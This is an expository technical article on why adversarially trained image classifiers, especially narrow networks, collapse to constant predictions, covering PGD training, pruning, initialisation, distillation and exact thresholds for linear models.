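# Degenerate solutions in adversarial training: constant predictions and dead units in narrow networks

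## Adversarial training, ReLU networks and the constant classifier

A degenerate solution in adversarial training is a trained network that gives the same output for every input. Adversarial training is the usual way to make image classifiers withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets them wrong. The method trains a network on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find. Training produces a degenerate solution most often when the network is narrow and the attacker may make large changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), on which most later adversarial training is based, reported that small networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input when trained adversarially, even though they could become accurate in ordinary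 training.

### Classifiers and ReLU networks

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. For an image, the input x is a long list of pixel values, and the network computes from it K numbers, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. People usually care about accuracy, the share of correct predictions, but *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that it is not differentiable, so gradient methods cannot optimize it directly. Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln p_y for an example, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1 and 0.69 when p_y is one half. It grows without limit as p_y approaches zero, so a confident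 mistake produces a much larger loss than an undecided answer.

The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and applies a simple function to it. In a ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, z), whose slope is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. When an input makes z negative, the unit outputs zero, and for that input no gradient passes back through it to its incoming weights. This does no harm as long as z is positive for other inputs. A unit that outputs zero for every training input is dead, and if every unit in a layer is dead, the network is constant unless a connection bypasses that layer.

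Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of units in a layer or, in a convolutional layer, the number of filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. The smallest network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on network size had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) started with the same network and multiplied the width of every layer by a factor w. At w = 16, the network has 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, the size that Mądry and colleagues used for their main result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

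Ordinary training on MNIST works with a very narrow network. In *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021), a network with one hidden layer of 30 units averages 96.11% accuracy.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training starts from an exact statement of what the attacker may do. In most of the work on this subject, the attacker may add to the input x any perturbation δ that changes no single pixel by more than ε, the radius. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the customary radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Mądry and colleagues wrote the training problem as

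$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and the expectation for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: with the weights as they are, find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. The order matters. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, a point that the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses.

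Solving the inner problem exactly for every example at every update would take far too long. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution by repeating one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current altered image xᵗ. It keeps only the sign of each component, which is +1 where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and −1 where a darker one would. It then moves each pixel by the step size α in that direction. Finally, the projection Π, which is clipping for this kind of radius, returns any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. With a radius of 0.3, a pixel whose original value is 0.50 must stay between 0.20 and 0.80. If it is at 0.795 and the step adds 0.01, the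 projection returns it from 0.805 to 0.80.

Mądry and colleagues started each attack at a random point within the radius, and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They then updated the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update, because it shows that the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient at the maximising point. Strictly, the theorem does not cover ReLU networks, or attacks that find only an approximate maximum. They nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when the network was large enough. An attack of N steps makes training roughly N times slower, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free*.

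Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can perturb each input within the allowed radius.

Certified training keeps the same min-max problem and replaces the inner maximum differently. PGD produces one particular bad input, and some other input within the radius may be worse, so the loss it reports is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training computes a number that the worst-case loss provably cannot exceed, and minimises that instead, as *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) sets out. The two methods thus approach the same quantity from opposite sides:

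$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\; L_{\mathrm{upper}}(\theta,x,y)$$

The upper bound is usually computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper limits for every unit through the network, layer by layer. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training are based on IBP. A low upper bound guarantees a low loss under every attack within the radius, including unknown ones. But the bound can be well above the true worst-case loss, and training then reduces a loss that no attack could cause.

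### The constant classifier and how to recognise it

A constant classifier outputs the same logits for every input x, so no attack can change its prediction. A PGD step leaves the image unchanged because the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero.

A classifier's worst-case loss is its loss on the unchanged input plus the most an attacker can add. An attacker can add nothing to the loss of a constant classifier, and under a strong attack this advantage can outweigh another classifier's much higher accuracy. For example, a ten-class network might, under attack, give the true class a probability of 0.99 on half of the examples and 0.001 on the other half. Its robust accuracy is 50%, which would be respectable on CIFAR-10, but its average loss is about 3.46. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 regardless of the input has a loss of only 2.30, so training to minimise the loss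 favours this uniform prediction over the more accurate network. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about single units, that adversarial training implicitly favours dead ones because their zero output doesn't depend on the perturbation.

The loss is the first thing to check. The best constant output gives each class a probability equal to its share q_k of the training data, and its loss is −Σ q_k ln q_k. This is ln 10 = 2.303 for ten equally common classes and ln 2 = 0.693 for two. The MNIST digits are slightly uneven. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists training counts ranging from 5,421 fives to 6,742 ones, and the best constant loss for this distribution is about 2.301. A freshly initialised network usually starts near these values because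 its logits are small and its probabilities nearly equal. The loss curve of a failed run can therefore be flat from the first batch, with no visible collapse.

The second sign is that clean and robust accuracy are equal, since the attack changes nothing. Both equal the share of test inputs that belong to the one class the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes according to *Prune Responsibly* (2020), that share is 10% for every class. On MNIST it depends on the class. A model that always predicted "zero" would score 9.80%, while one that always predicted "one" would score 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Ones are also the most frequent training digit, so the best constant output favours them slightly. Ye and colleagues report both clean and robust accuracy of 11.35% on MNIST and 10.00% on CIFAR-10 for their narrowest networks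 without residual connections (links that bypass layers).

The MNIST accuracy is stronger evidence of a constant prediction than the CIFAR-10 accuracy, because random guessing would also give 10% on CIFAR-10 but would be unlikely to match the exact share of ones in MNIST. Even so, accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so a network whose logits vary too little to change the prediction has the same accuracy as one whose logits are constant. Comparing the logits for a few different images shows which kind of network it is.

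The pattern also occurs outside narrow networks. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained detectors of AI-generated images. Clean and robust accuracy stagnated around 50%, chance level for two classes, and one detector gave real and fake images almost identical scores. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, collapsed on this task but not when they trained it to tell dogs from cats, so collapse depends on the data as well as the size of the network.

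Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of training against one-step attacks, which take a single PGD step, typically as long as the perturbation radius. It differs from collapse to a constant classifier because the model still tells the classes apart. Wong and colleagues, for example, obtained a CIFAR-10 network with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) closely tracks a run in which clean accuracy even rose from 73% to 80% within 100 batches while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

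### Optimum or failed search

Loss and accuracy can show that a network's output is constant, but not why. Sometimes no classifier can do better than a constant one. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), an 18-layer network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 never rose above 10% test accuracy at radii of 127/255 and 255/255. At 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the altered image carries no reliable information about the class, and no classifier of any size can have a lower worst-case loss than the best constant one.

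At smaller radii the same symptoms are harder to interpret. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that on MNIST, adversarial training no longer reduced the loss once the radius exceeded about 0.35. A modified training procedure succeeded at those radii, so the constant output was evidently not the optimum. More capacity (the range of functions a network can represent) does not always help. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) found that training at larger radii generally ended at the loss of random guessing, and that the advantage of larger architectures mostly disappeared beyond the smallest radius.

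Liu and colleagues argue that good robust solutions often exist for narrow networks, but that training at a fixed radius fails to find them. Ye and colleagues likewise describe the 11.35% result, where most of their small networks stopped, as a saddle point, meaning that the loss there is flat but not minimal. If they are right, a better training procedure could find a better solution, but if the constant output is the optimum, only a smaller radius or a different network can help. Is the constant output the best this network can do at this radius, or did training get stuck?

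## What happens when small networks are trained against PGD attacks

The first evidence of the collapse came from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width of a small MNIST network, starting at w = 1. They trained each size separately on unchanged images, images from a one-step attack and images from PGD, with a radius of 0.3 for both attacks.

The smallest networks learned when trained on unchanged images but collapsed when trained against PGD. Larger networks could learn against PGD, and their final adversarial loss was lower the larger they were. The network behind the main result (w = 16) correctly classified 98.8% of unchanged test images and 89.3% under an attack that took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

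Training on the weaker one-step attack did not help. At this radius, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of altered images that the attack produces, a failure known as label leaking. They did poorly on unchanged images and had no robustness to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of capacity. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points in a plane. If an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, the boundary has to separate the squares, and a straight line may cut through some of them. A boundary that avoids them all can be much more complicated. On this view, a small network cannot represent such a boundary, so it can gain robustness only by losing accuracy on clean images. Kim and Wang (2022) adopt this explanation in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, writing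 that PGD training may collapse to a constant function when a network has only enough capacity for ordinary training.

The experiment itself shows only where training ended, not whether the small network had better weights available.

### Accuracy at each width

Ye and colleagues used the same family of MNIST networks and published the accuracy at every width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width factor w. Most of the weights connect the filters to the hidden units, with 12,544 of these connections at w = 1 and 3.2 million at w = 16. Ye and colleagues used the same attack as Mądry and colleagues and trained for 83 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

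They also trained two families of networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. LeNet has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, like the MNIST networks. ResNet-18 has 18 layers with residual connections, and they scaled it so that w = 16 is the full size. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent, after PGD training from scratch.

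| Width factor w | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 57.16 / 34.40 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 71.16 / 42.45 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 77.35 / 44.99 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 77.26 / 47.28 |
| 16 | 99.02 / 94.65 | 74.91 / 38.65 | 82.71 / 49.31 |

Ordinary training worked for all of these networks. The MNIST network reached 98.25% clean accuracy at w = 1 and 98.72% at w = 2, and the smallest CIFAR-10 LeNet reached 74.84%, but their robust accuracy was practically zero.

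On MNIST, doubling the width from w = 2 to w = 4 raises robust accuracy from the level of a constant prediction to 91.38%, and no width in the table gives an accuracy in between. Increasing the width further to w = 16 adds only about 3 points.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with a sixteenth of the usual width learned, while the smallest LeNet collapsed despite having more weights. The LeNet's fully connected layers alone contain 58,920 weights. A full ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million, and the narrow version has roughly 1/256 as many, or about 44,000. The ResNet is deeper, has residual connections and uses batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer during training. Architecture therefore matters as well as size, although this comparison cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

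### A small robust network obtained by pruning

Ye and colleagues then made small networks by pruning a wide network (removing parts of it) while training it against PGD. In their main experiments, they pruned whole filters and reduced every layer by the same proportion, so a network pruned to w = 1 has the same architecture as one that starts at w = 1.

The difficulty is that gradient descent cannot directly enforce a limit such as "at most two filters in this layer may be non-zero". Ye and colleagues used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem in two. It keeps the ordinary weights θ, which are free to take any value, and a second copy z, which always obeys the limit. A third set of numbers, u, accumulates the disagreement between the two. Each round has four steps:

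1. PGD attacks a batch of images using the current weights θ.
2. Adam updates θ to lower the loss on the attacked images plus a penalty for differing from the pruned copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|_2^2$$

3. The method recomputes z. In each layer i, it takes θᵢ + uᵢ, keeps the permitted number of filters with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
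4. It adds the remaining difference, θᵢ − zᵢ, to uᵢ (in the standard scaled form of ADMM), so that a persistent disagreement produces a stronger pull in the next round.

The penalty weight ρ was only 0.001, so the surplus filters shrank gradually, and the remaining filters could adjust to replace them while adversarial training continued. The table shows the results on MNIST, again as clean and robust accuracy.

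| Starting width | Pruned to w = 1 | Pruned to w = 2 | Pruned to w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | – | – |
| w = 4 | 96.22 / 89.41 | 97.68 / 91.77 | – |
| w = 8 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 98.87 / 94.27 |
| w = 16 | 96.19 / 87.79 | 98.07 / 89.95 | 98.87 / 94.77 |

The network pruned from w = 8 to w = 1 has 92.16% robust accuracy, slightly more than a network four times as wide trained from scratch. Copying its weights into a new w = 1 network would give the same classifier, so the small architecture can represent a robust solution. The capacity explanation, taken literally, is therefore wrong for this network at this radius.

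PGD might have missed perturbations that fool the pruned network, in which case its true robustness would be lower. Ye and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss, and the network still classified 92.33% of examples correctly. Its accuracy was at least 93.47% against attacks prepared on the larger networks, which do not depend on the small network's own gradients. These tests do not prove that the network is robust, but they make a large hidden weakness seem unlikely.

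The other objection, that the constant output might still have the lower loss, is implausible on a rough calculation. Ye and colleagues do not report the pruned network's loss, but they do report that it fails on 7.84% of attacked images. Even if its correct answers had an average loss of 0.3, its failures would need an average loss of about 26 to bring the overall average up to the constant output's 2.30. The network would have to give the true class a probability of less than one in a hundred billion on a typical failure. The constant output was therefore almost certainly not the minimum of the training loss.

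Pruning from w = 2 failed (first row of the table), presumably because the w = 2 network had never learned anything. The extra width seems to be necessary at the start of training, when the network has to find a robust solution, and much less necessary afterwards.

Pruning also improved networks that could learn from scratch. At w = 4, the MNIST network reached 94.77% robust accuracy when pruned from w = 16, against 91.38% when trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, pruning raised the smallest ResNet's robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points. So training from scratch can miss better weights even when it does not collapse. The smallest CIFAR-10 LeNet, which gave a constant output when trained from scratch, reached as much as 53.30% clean and 32.41% robust accuracy with pruning.

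Pruning during training is not essential. Ye and colleagues also pruned ResNets after adversarial training. Without further training, almost all of these networks fell to 10% accuracy. After retraining, the network pruned from w = 16 to w = 1 reached 60.26% clean and 36.18% robust accuracy, compared with 64.17% and 37.99% for ADMM, which prunes during training. When they removed a large share of a LeNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, pruning after training failed, and so did a simpler method of pruning during training. ADMM succeeded in the same training time.

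### Starting weights and optimisers

If a good solution exists, the small network may only need better starting weights to reach it, and these might be found inside a larger network. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed for ordinary training, is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone, provided it keeps its original starting weights.

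Ye and colleagues gave small MNIST networks starting weights inherited from larger ones, then trained them against PGD without pruning. Every w = 1 network collapsed, whichever size its weights came from. At w = 2, the networks that inherited from w = 4 and w = 16 also collapsed, but the one that inherited from w = 8 reached 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy.

This result contradicts the paper's abstract, which concludes that a small model cannot achieve robustness or high accuracy from scratch even with inherited weights. The two neighbouring attempts failed, so this one success does not establish that inheriting weights is dependable, but it does show that a w = 2 network can get from its starting weights to a robust solution under ordinary PGD training, without pruning.

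They also trained the w = 1 network for 300 epochs with each combination of seven initialisation methods and three optimisation procedures. The initialisation methods differ in the distribution and scale of the random starting weights. The optimisation procedures were Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and a schedule that lowers the step size along a cosine curve. They ran each combination ten times with different random seeds and published the averages.

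Nineteen of the 21 averages are exactly 11.35% for both clean and robust accuracy. Since no constant prediction can score higher than 11.35% on MNIST, all 190 runs behind these averages almost certainly ended with the same constant prediction. Both exceptions used Adam, and their averages combine runs with very different outcomes.

With "Kaiming normal" initialisation, which draws weights from a normal distribution scaled to suit ReLU units, the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust. Ye and colleagues say that one run in ten succeeded. If the other nine scored 11.35%, the successful run had a clean accuracy of

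$$10\times19.68-9\times11.35=94.65\%$$

and the same calculation gives a robust accuracy of 88.05%. They describe the accuracy of the exceptions as much worse than that of the smallest pruned network. That is true of the averages, but the successful run itself was slightly more robust than the network pruned from w = 16 to w = 1, which had 87.79%. It was about 4 points less robust than the best pruned network.

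With uniform initialisation, the ten runs averaged 78.86% clean and 70.47% robust accuracy. At least eight must have escaped, because if only seven had, their mean clean accuracy would have to be about 108%. If exactly eight escaped, those eight averaged 95.7% clean and 85.3% robust accuracy.

Ye and colleagues conclude that it is "extremely difficult" to train a small model adversarially from scratch. Their table supports this for most of the combinations of initialisation and optimiser they tried, but with one of them the smallest network usually learned. The uniform initialisation used in that combination failed in all ten runs with SGD and in all ten with the cosine schedule, so neither the starting weights nor the optimiser was enough alone. A fixed limit on what the network can represent would not depend on either, so it alone would not explain these failures.

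Their explanation is that wide networks have so many weights that training can usually reach a good solution, while small ones get stuck at saddle points. This fits the results better than a lack of capacity does. It also suggests that other changes to the course of training could help, such as starting with a small perturbation radius and raising it gradually.

### Replications and collapse in larger networks

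Kim and Wang found the same boundary on MNIST, even though they used SGD and an attack of 10 larger steps. Their smallest network had 1 and 2 filters and 32 hidden units, and each larger network doubled the numbers of the one before. The three smallest networks collapsed under PGD training at a radius of 0.3, while the larger ones did not. The second and third smallest correspond to w = 1 and w = 2.

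They also tried a modified attack on the same networks. It leaves an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it. Otherwise, it stops and goes back one step as soon as the probability of the true class falls below a threshold c. With c = 0.7, a confidently classified image has a loss of at most −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 under attack. A constant output loses most of its advantage because its loss of 2.30 is far higher.

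Kim and Wang varied c from 0 to 0.9 and found only one collapse, in the smallest network at c = 0. A threshold of zero never interrupts the attack, so the only difference from ordinary PGD training is that misclassified images stay unchanged. This was enough to prevent collapse in the networks equivalent to w = 1 and w = 2, probably because a network drifting towards a constant output misclassifies more images, and even a small network can learn from these images when they are left unperturbed. However, a high c protects clean accuracy partly by weakening the attack.

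Kim and Wang had first trained the networks on clean images. Their ordinary PGD runs probably started the same way, since the settings match. If so, starting from an accurate classifier does not prevent the collapse.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, reproduced the collapse by removing 80% of the weights from a LeNet, resetting the rest to their starting values and training the network against PGD on MNIST. The network became unstable and eventually put every image in the same class, with an accuracy of 11.42%. When they did the same with VGG-16, which has about 30 million weights, they found winning tickets. They attribute Ye and colleagues' earlier negative result to the small network's limited capacity. But a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed still has about 6 million, so this experiment shows that large networks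 are easier to train and does not settle why small ones fail.

A large network can also collapse if the task is hard enough. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* reports that training on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 from random weights failed with SGD and Adam at several learning rates, with batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, and with different attack settings. A standard ResNet-18 failed too, although it has residual connections and should have had ample capacity. Networks did train with one-step attacks at this radius, but they only appeared robust because their gradients had become useless to an attacker.

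A smaller radius does not always solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues' detectors of AI-generated images collapsed at a radius of 8/255, and when they reduced the radius for one detector, training still failed to converge. Width is therefore one of several factors that affect whether adversarial training begins to make progress.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many distinct features a network represents by using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split its internal activity into separate components. In MNIST networks with a single hidden layer, adversarial training reduced the number of features when the layer had 8 to 32 units and increased it when the layer had 128 to 512. Whether the number fell or rose depended on how demanding the task was relative to the network's capacity. A constant classifier would be the extreme case of such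 a reduction, since its output uses no features, but the experiment did not test whether training could have produced better weights in the narrow networks.

### Later work on pruning and distillation

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that pruning can produce small robust networks, but they disagree about what the small network needs to inherit from the large one. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained large networks, pruned them in one step and trained them again. Before pruning, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 82.84% clean accuracy and 49.40% robust accuracy. Removing 90% of its individual weights gave 83.89% and 47.09%, while pruning whole filters at the same rate gave 78.87% and 46.24%.

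They found that pruned networks were more robust when they kept their trained weights than when they started again from random ones. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they also found winning tickets under adversarial training. In their review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) report one proposed explanation, that Ye and colleagues removed whole filters whereas the successful search removed individual weights. Removing individual weights leaves much more freedom in choosing what to keep. The networks were also far larger than the MNIST ones, so size may partly explain the disagreement. The single success at w = 2 suggests that inherited starting weights can sometimes help even in a narrow network.

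Newer methods choose which weights to keep more carefully. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes two of them. HYDRA learns an importance score for each weight by lowering the adversarial loss, then keeps the weights with the highest scores and trains them further against attacks. This can preserve small weights that matter for robustness, whereas pruning by size would remove them. HARP also learns how much to prune from each layer. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, HYDRA achieved better accuracy and robustness than the ADMM method but still fell short of the unpruned networks. They also found fairly consistent evidence that, beyond some degree of compression, robustness falls before clean accuracy does.

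Robust subnetworks can exist before any weights have been trained. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports finding them within randomly initialised networks, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes a similar search in networks whose weights are fixed at +1 or −1. This kind of search only selects which connections to keep. These results are further evidence that finding a robust function and representing one are separate problems, although the search needs a larger network to select from.

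Distillation offers another way to use a large network. A small "student" learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to each class, which contain more information than the correct label alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* explains that the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that the adversarial version applies it to attacked images. With the teacher's probabilities p_T taken from the clean image and the student's p_S from the attacked one, it is

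$$\sum_{k} p_{T,k}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_{T,k}(x)}{p_{S,k}(x+\delta)}$$

Goldblum and colleagues introduced this approach, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), which also describes several successors. Some use the teacher's outputs for both clean and attacked images, and others use two teachers, one for accuracy and one for robustness. The student must still train against attacks or learn from a teacher that did. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites research showing that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation transfers it efficiently.

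A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) traces this to whether attacks on the student also fool the teacher. Students became more robust when a larger share of these attacks transferred, and giving such examples more weight in training improved results with previously disappointing teachers. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a second altered image within the same radius, chosen so that the teacher's loss is no higher than on the clean image, and report consistent robustness gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

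These gains do not show that distillation would keep a network from collapsing. The student in the experiments on transferred attacks was a ResNet-18, which can learn against PGD on CIFAR-10 without a teacher. Distillation also does not remove the advantage of a constant output, which no attack can change. The direct evidence that the narrow MNIST networks can reach a robust solution comes from pruning, the few successful starts and the modified attack.

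## When a constant output is the best a model can do

The narrow MNIST networks collapsed even though better weights existed. In a linear classifier, however, a constant output can be the global minimum of the adversarial loss, and the radius at which this happens can be calculated exactly.

### Linear classifiers at a large radius

A linear classifier computes the logit of class k as w_k·x, where x is the input and w_k has one weight for each input coordinate. If all the weights are zero, all the logits are zero, so each of the K classes has probability 1/K and the loss is ln K for every input. Liu and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that no other weights do better beyond some radius.

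For a model without a bias (a constant added to each logit), zero weights minimize the average worst-case loss if the radius is at least the norm of the largest training input. When the radius is at least the norm of an input x, the permitted region around x contains the origin, so the attacker can move x there. All the logits are zero at the origin whatever the weights are, which gives a loss of ln K. The worst-case loss on x is therefore at least ln K, and zero weights achieve this minimum on every example.

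Liu and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They construct a perturbation that pushes the input towards the wrong class m whose weights differ most from those of the true class y, and calculate that the loss exceeds ln K once ε is larger than

$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{\ln(K-1)-(w_m-w_y)\cdot x}{\|w_m-w_y\|_*}$$

where ‖·‖_* is a norm of the weights explained below. This threshold depends on the weights. With three or more classes it grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, so no single radius satisfies it for all weights. The theorem is still true, because the argument about the origin gives a radius that does not depend on the weights.

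If a constant output is optimal at one perturbation radius, it is also optimal at every larger radius. Enlarging the permitted region cannot lower any other classifier's worst-case loss, and it leaves the constant output's loss unchanged. This is also true of deep networks.

With a bias, the logits at the origin need not be zero, but a similar argument works if the attacker can move all the training examples to one common point. Any classifier must give them all the same probabilities there, so its average loss at that point cannot be lower than that of the best constant output. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniform mid-grey image is such a point, because every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey. Therefore, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 or more, no network can beat the best constant output on any image dataset. The usual radius for MNIST is 0.3, well below this threshold.

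### The exact threshold for two classes

For a linear classifier, the constant output often becomes optimal at a much smaller radius. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the model predicts +1 when its score w·x + b is positive, and the cross-entropy is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^{−y(w·x+b)}).

The attacker wants to lower y(w·x + b). The most that a perturbation of norm ε can lower it by is ε‖w‖_*, where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. The average worst-case loss is therefore

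$$R(w,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\epsilon\|w\|_*}\Big)$$

This function is convex in w and b, so any point where it does not decrease in any direction is a global minimum. The candidate is the best constant output, which has w = 0 and b chosen so that the model assigns every input a probability q of being positive, where q is the positive class's share of the training data.

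Now change the weights slightly in a direction u, and the bias at a rate c. For a positive example, the exponent changes at the rate −u·x − c + ε‖u‖_*, and the loss changes at 1 − q times that rate. For a negative example, the exponent changes at the rate u·x + c + ε‖u‖_*, and the factor is q. Averaging over the data gives the slope of the loss,

$$q(1-q)\Big[\,2\epsilon\|u\|_*-u\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)\Big]$$

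where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes. The bias has cancelled out. For a fixed ‖u‖_* = 1, the largest value of u·(μ₊ − μ₋) is the distance between the means in the attack's own norm. No direction leads downhill, and the constant classifier is optimal, exactly when

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|$$

This threshold does not depend on the class proportions or on how widely each class spreads around its mean. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between the means is their largest difference in any single coordinate. With more than two classes, the same calculation gives a threshold equal to the radius of the smallest ball, in the attack's norm, that contains all the class means.

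The distance between class means also appears in an earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which uses it to bound the robustness of linear classifiers. The paper concludes that when the means are close, any linear classifier with a low error rate must be fragile.

### The same threshold in linear regression

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found a matching result for models that predict a number instead of a class. Their model has weights β and no bias, and the loss is the squared error. The attacker can always increase the absolute error by ε‖β‖_*, so the average worst-case loss is

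$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot\beta|+\epsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

They prove that β = 0 minimises this loss if and only if

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\|\sum_i y_i x_i\|}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

With equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the sum in the numerator is n/2 times the difference between the class means, and the denominator is n. So the threshold is again half the distance between the means, even though the loss is different.

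At the other extreme, when the model has more weights than training examples and the examples are linearly independent, training with a small enough attack radius gives weights that fit the training data exactly. Between the two extremes, the attack acts like a penalty on large weights. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. Training against an ℓ∞ attack set some weights exactly to zero and gave results close to those of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Training against an ℓ2 attack resembled ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, except that at a large radius the adversarially trained weights were exactly zero.

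### How capacity changes the answer

The threshold can depend heavily on the model. For example, suppose there are two positive points at (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) and one negative point at (0, −0.5), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. The horizontal line x₂ = 0 separates the classes.

The mean of the positives is (0, 0.5), which is 1 unit directly above the negative example, so the threshold is ε = 0.5. When ε is smaller than this, the line classifies all three points correctly under attack. When ε is 0.5 or larger, the best linear classifier gives the positive class a probability of 2/3 for every input, for an average loss of 0.637. The first coordinate doesn't help because the positives lie on both sides of the negative.

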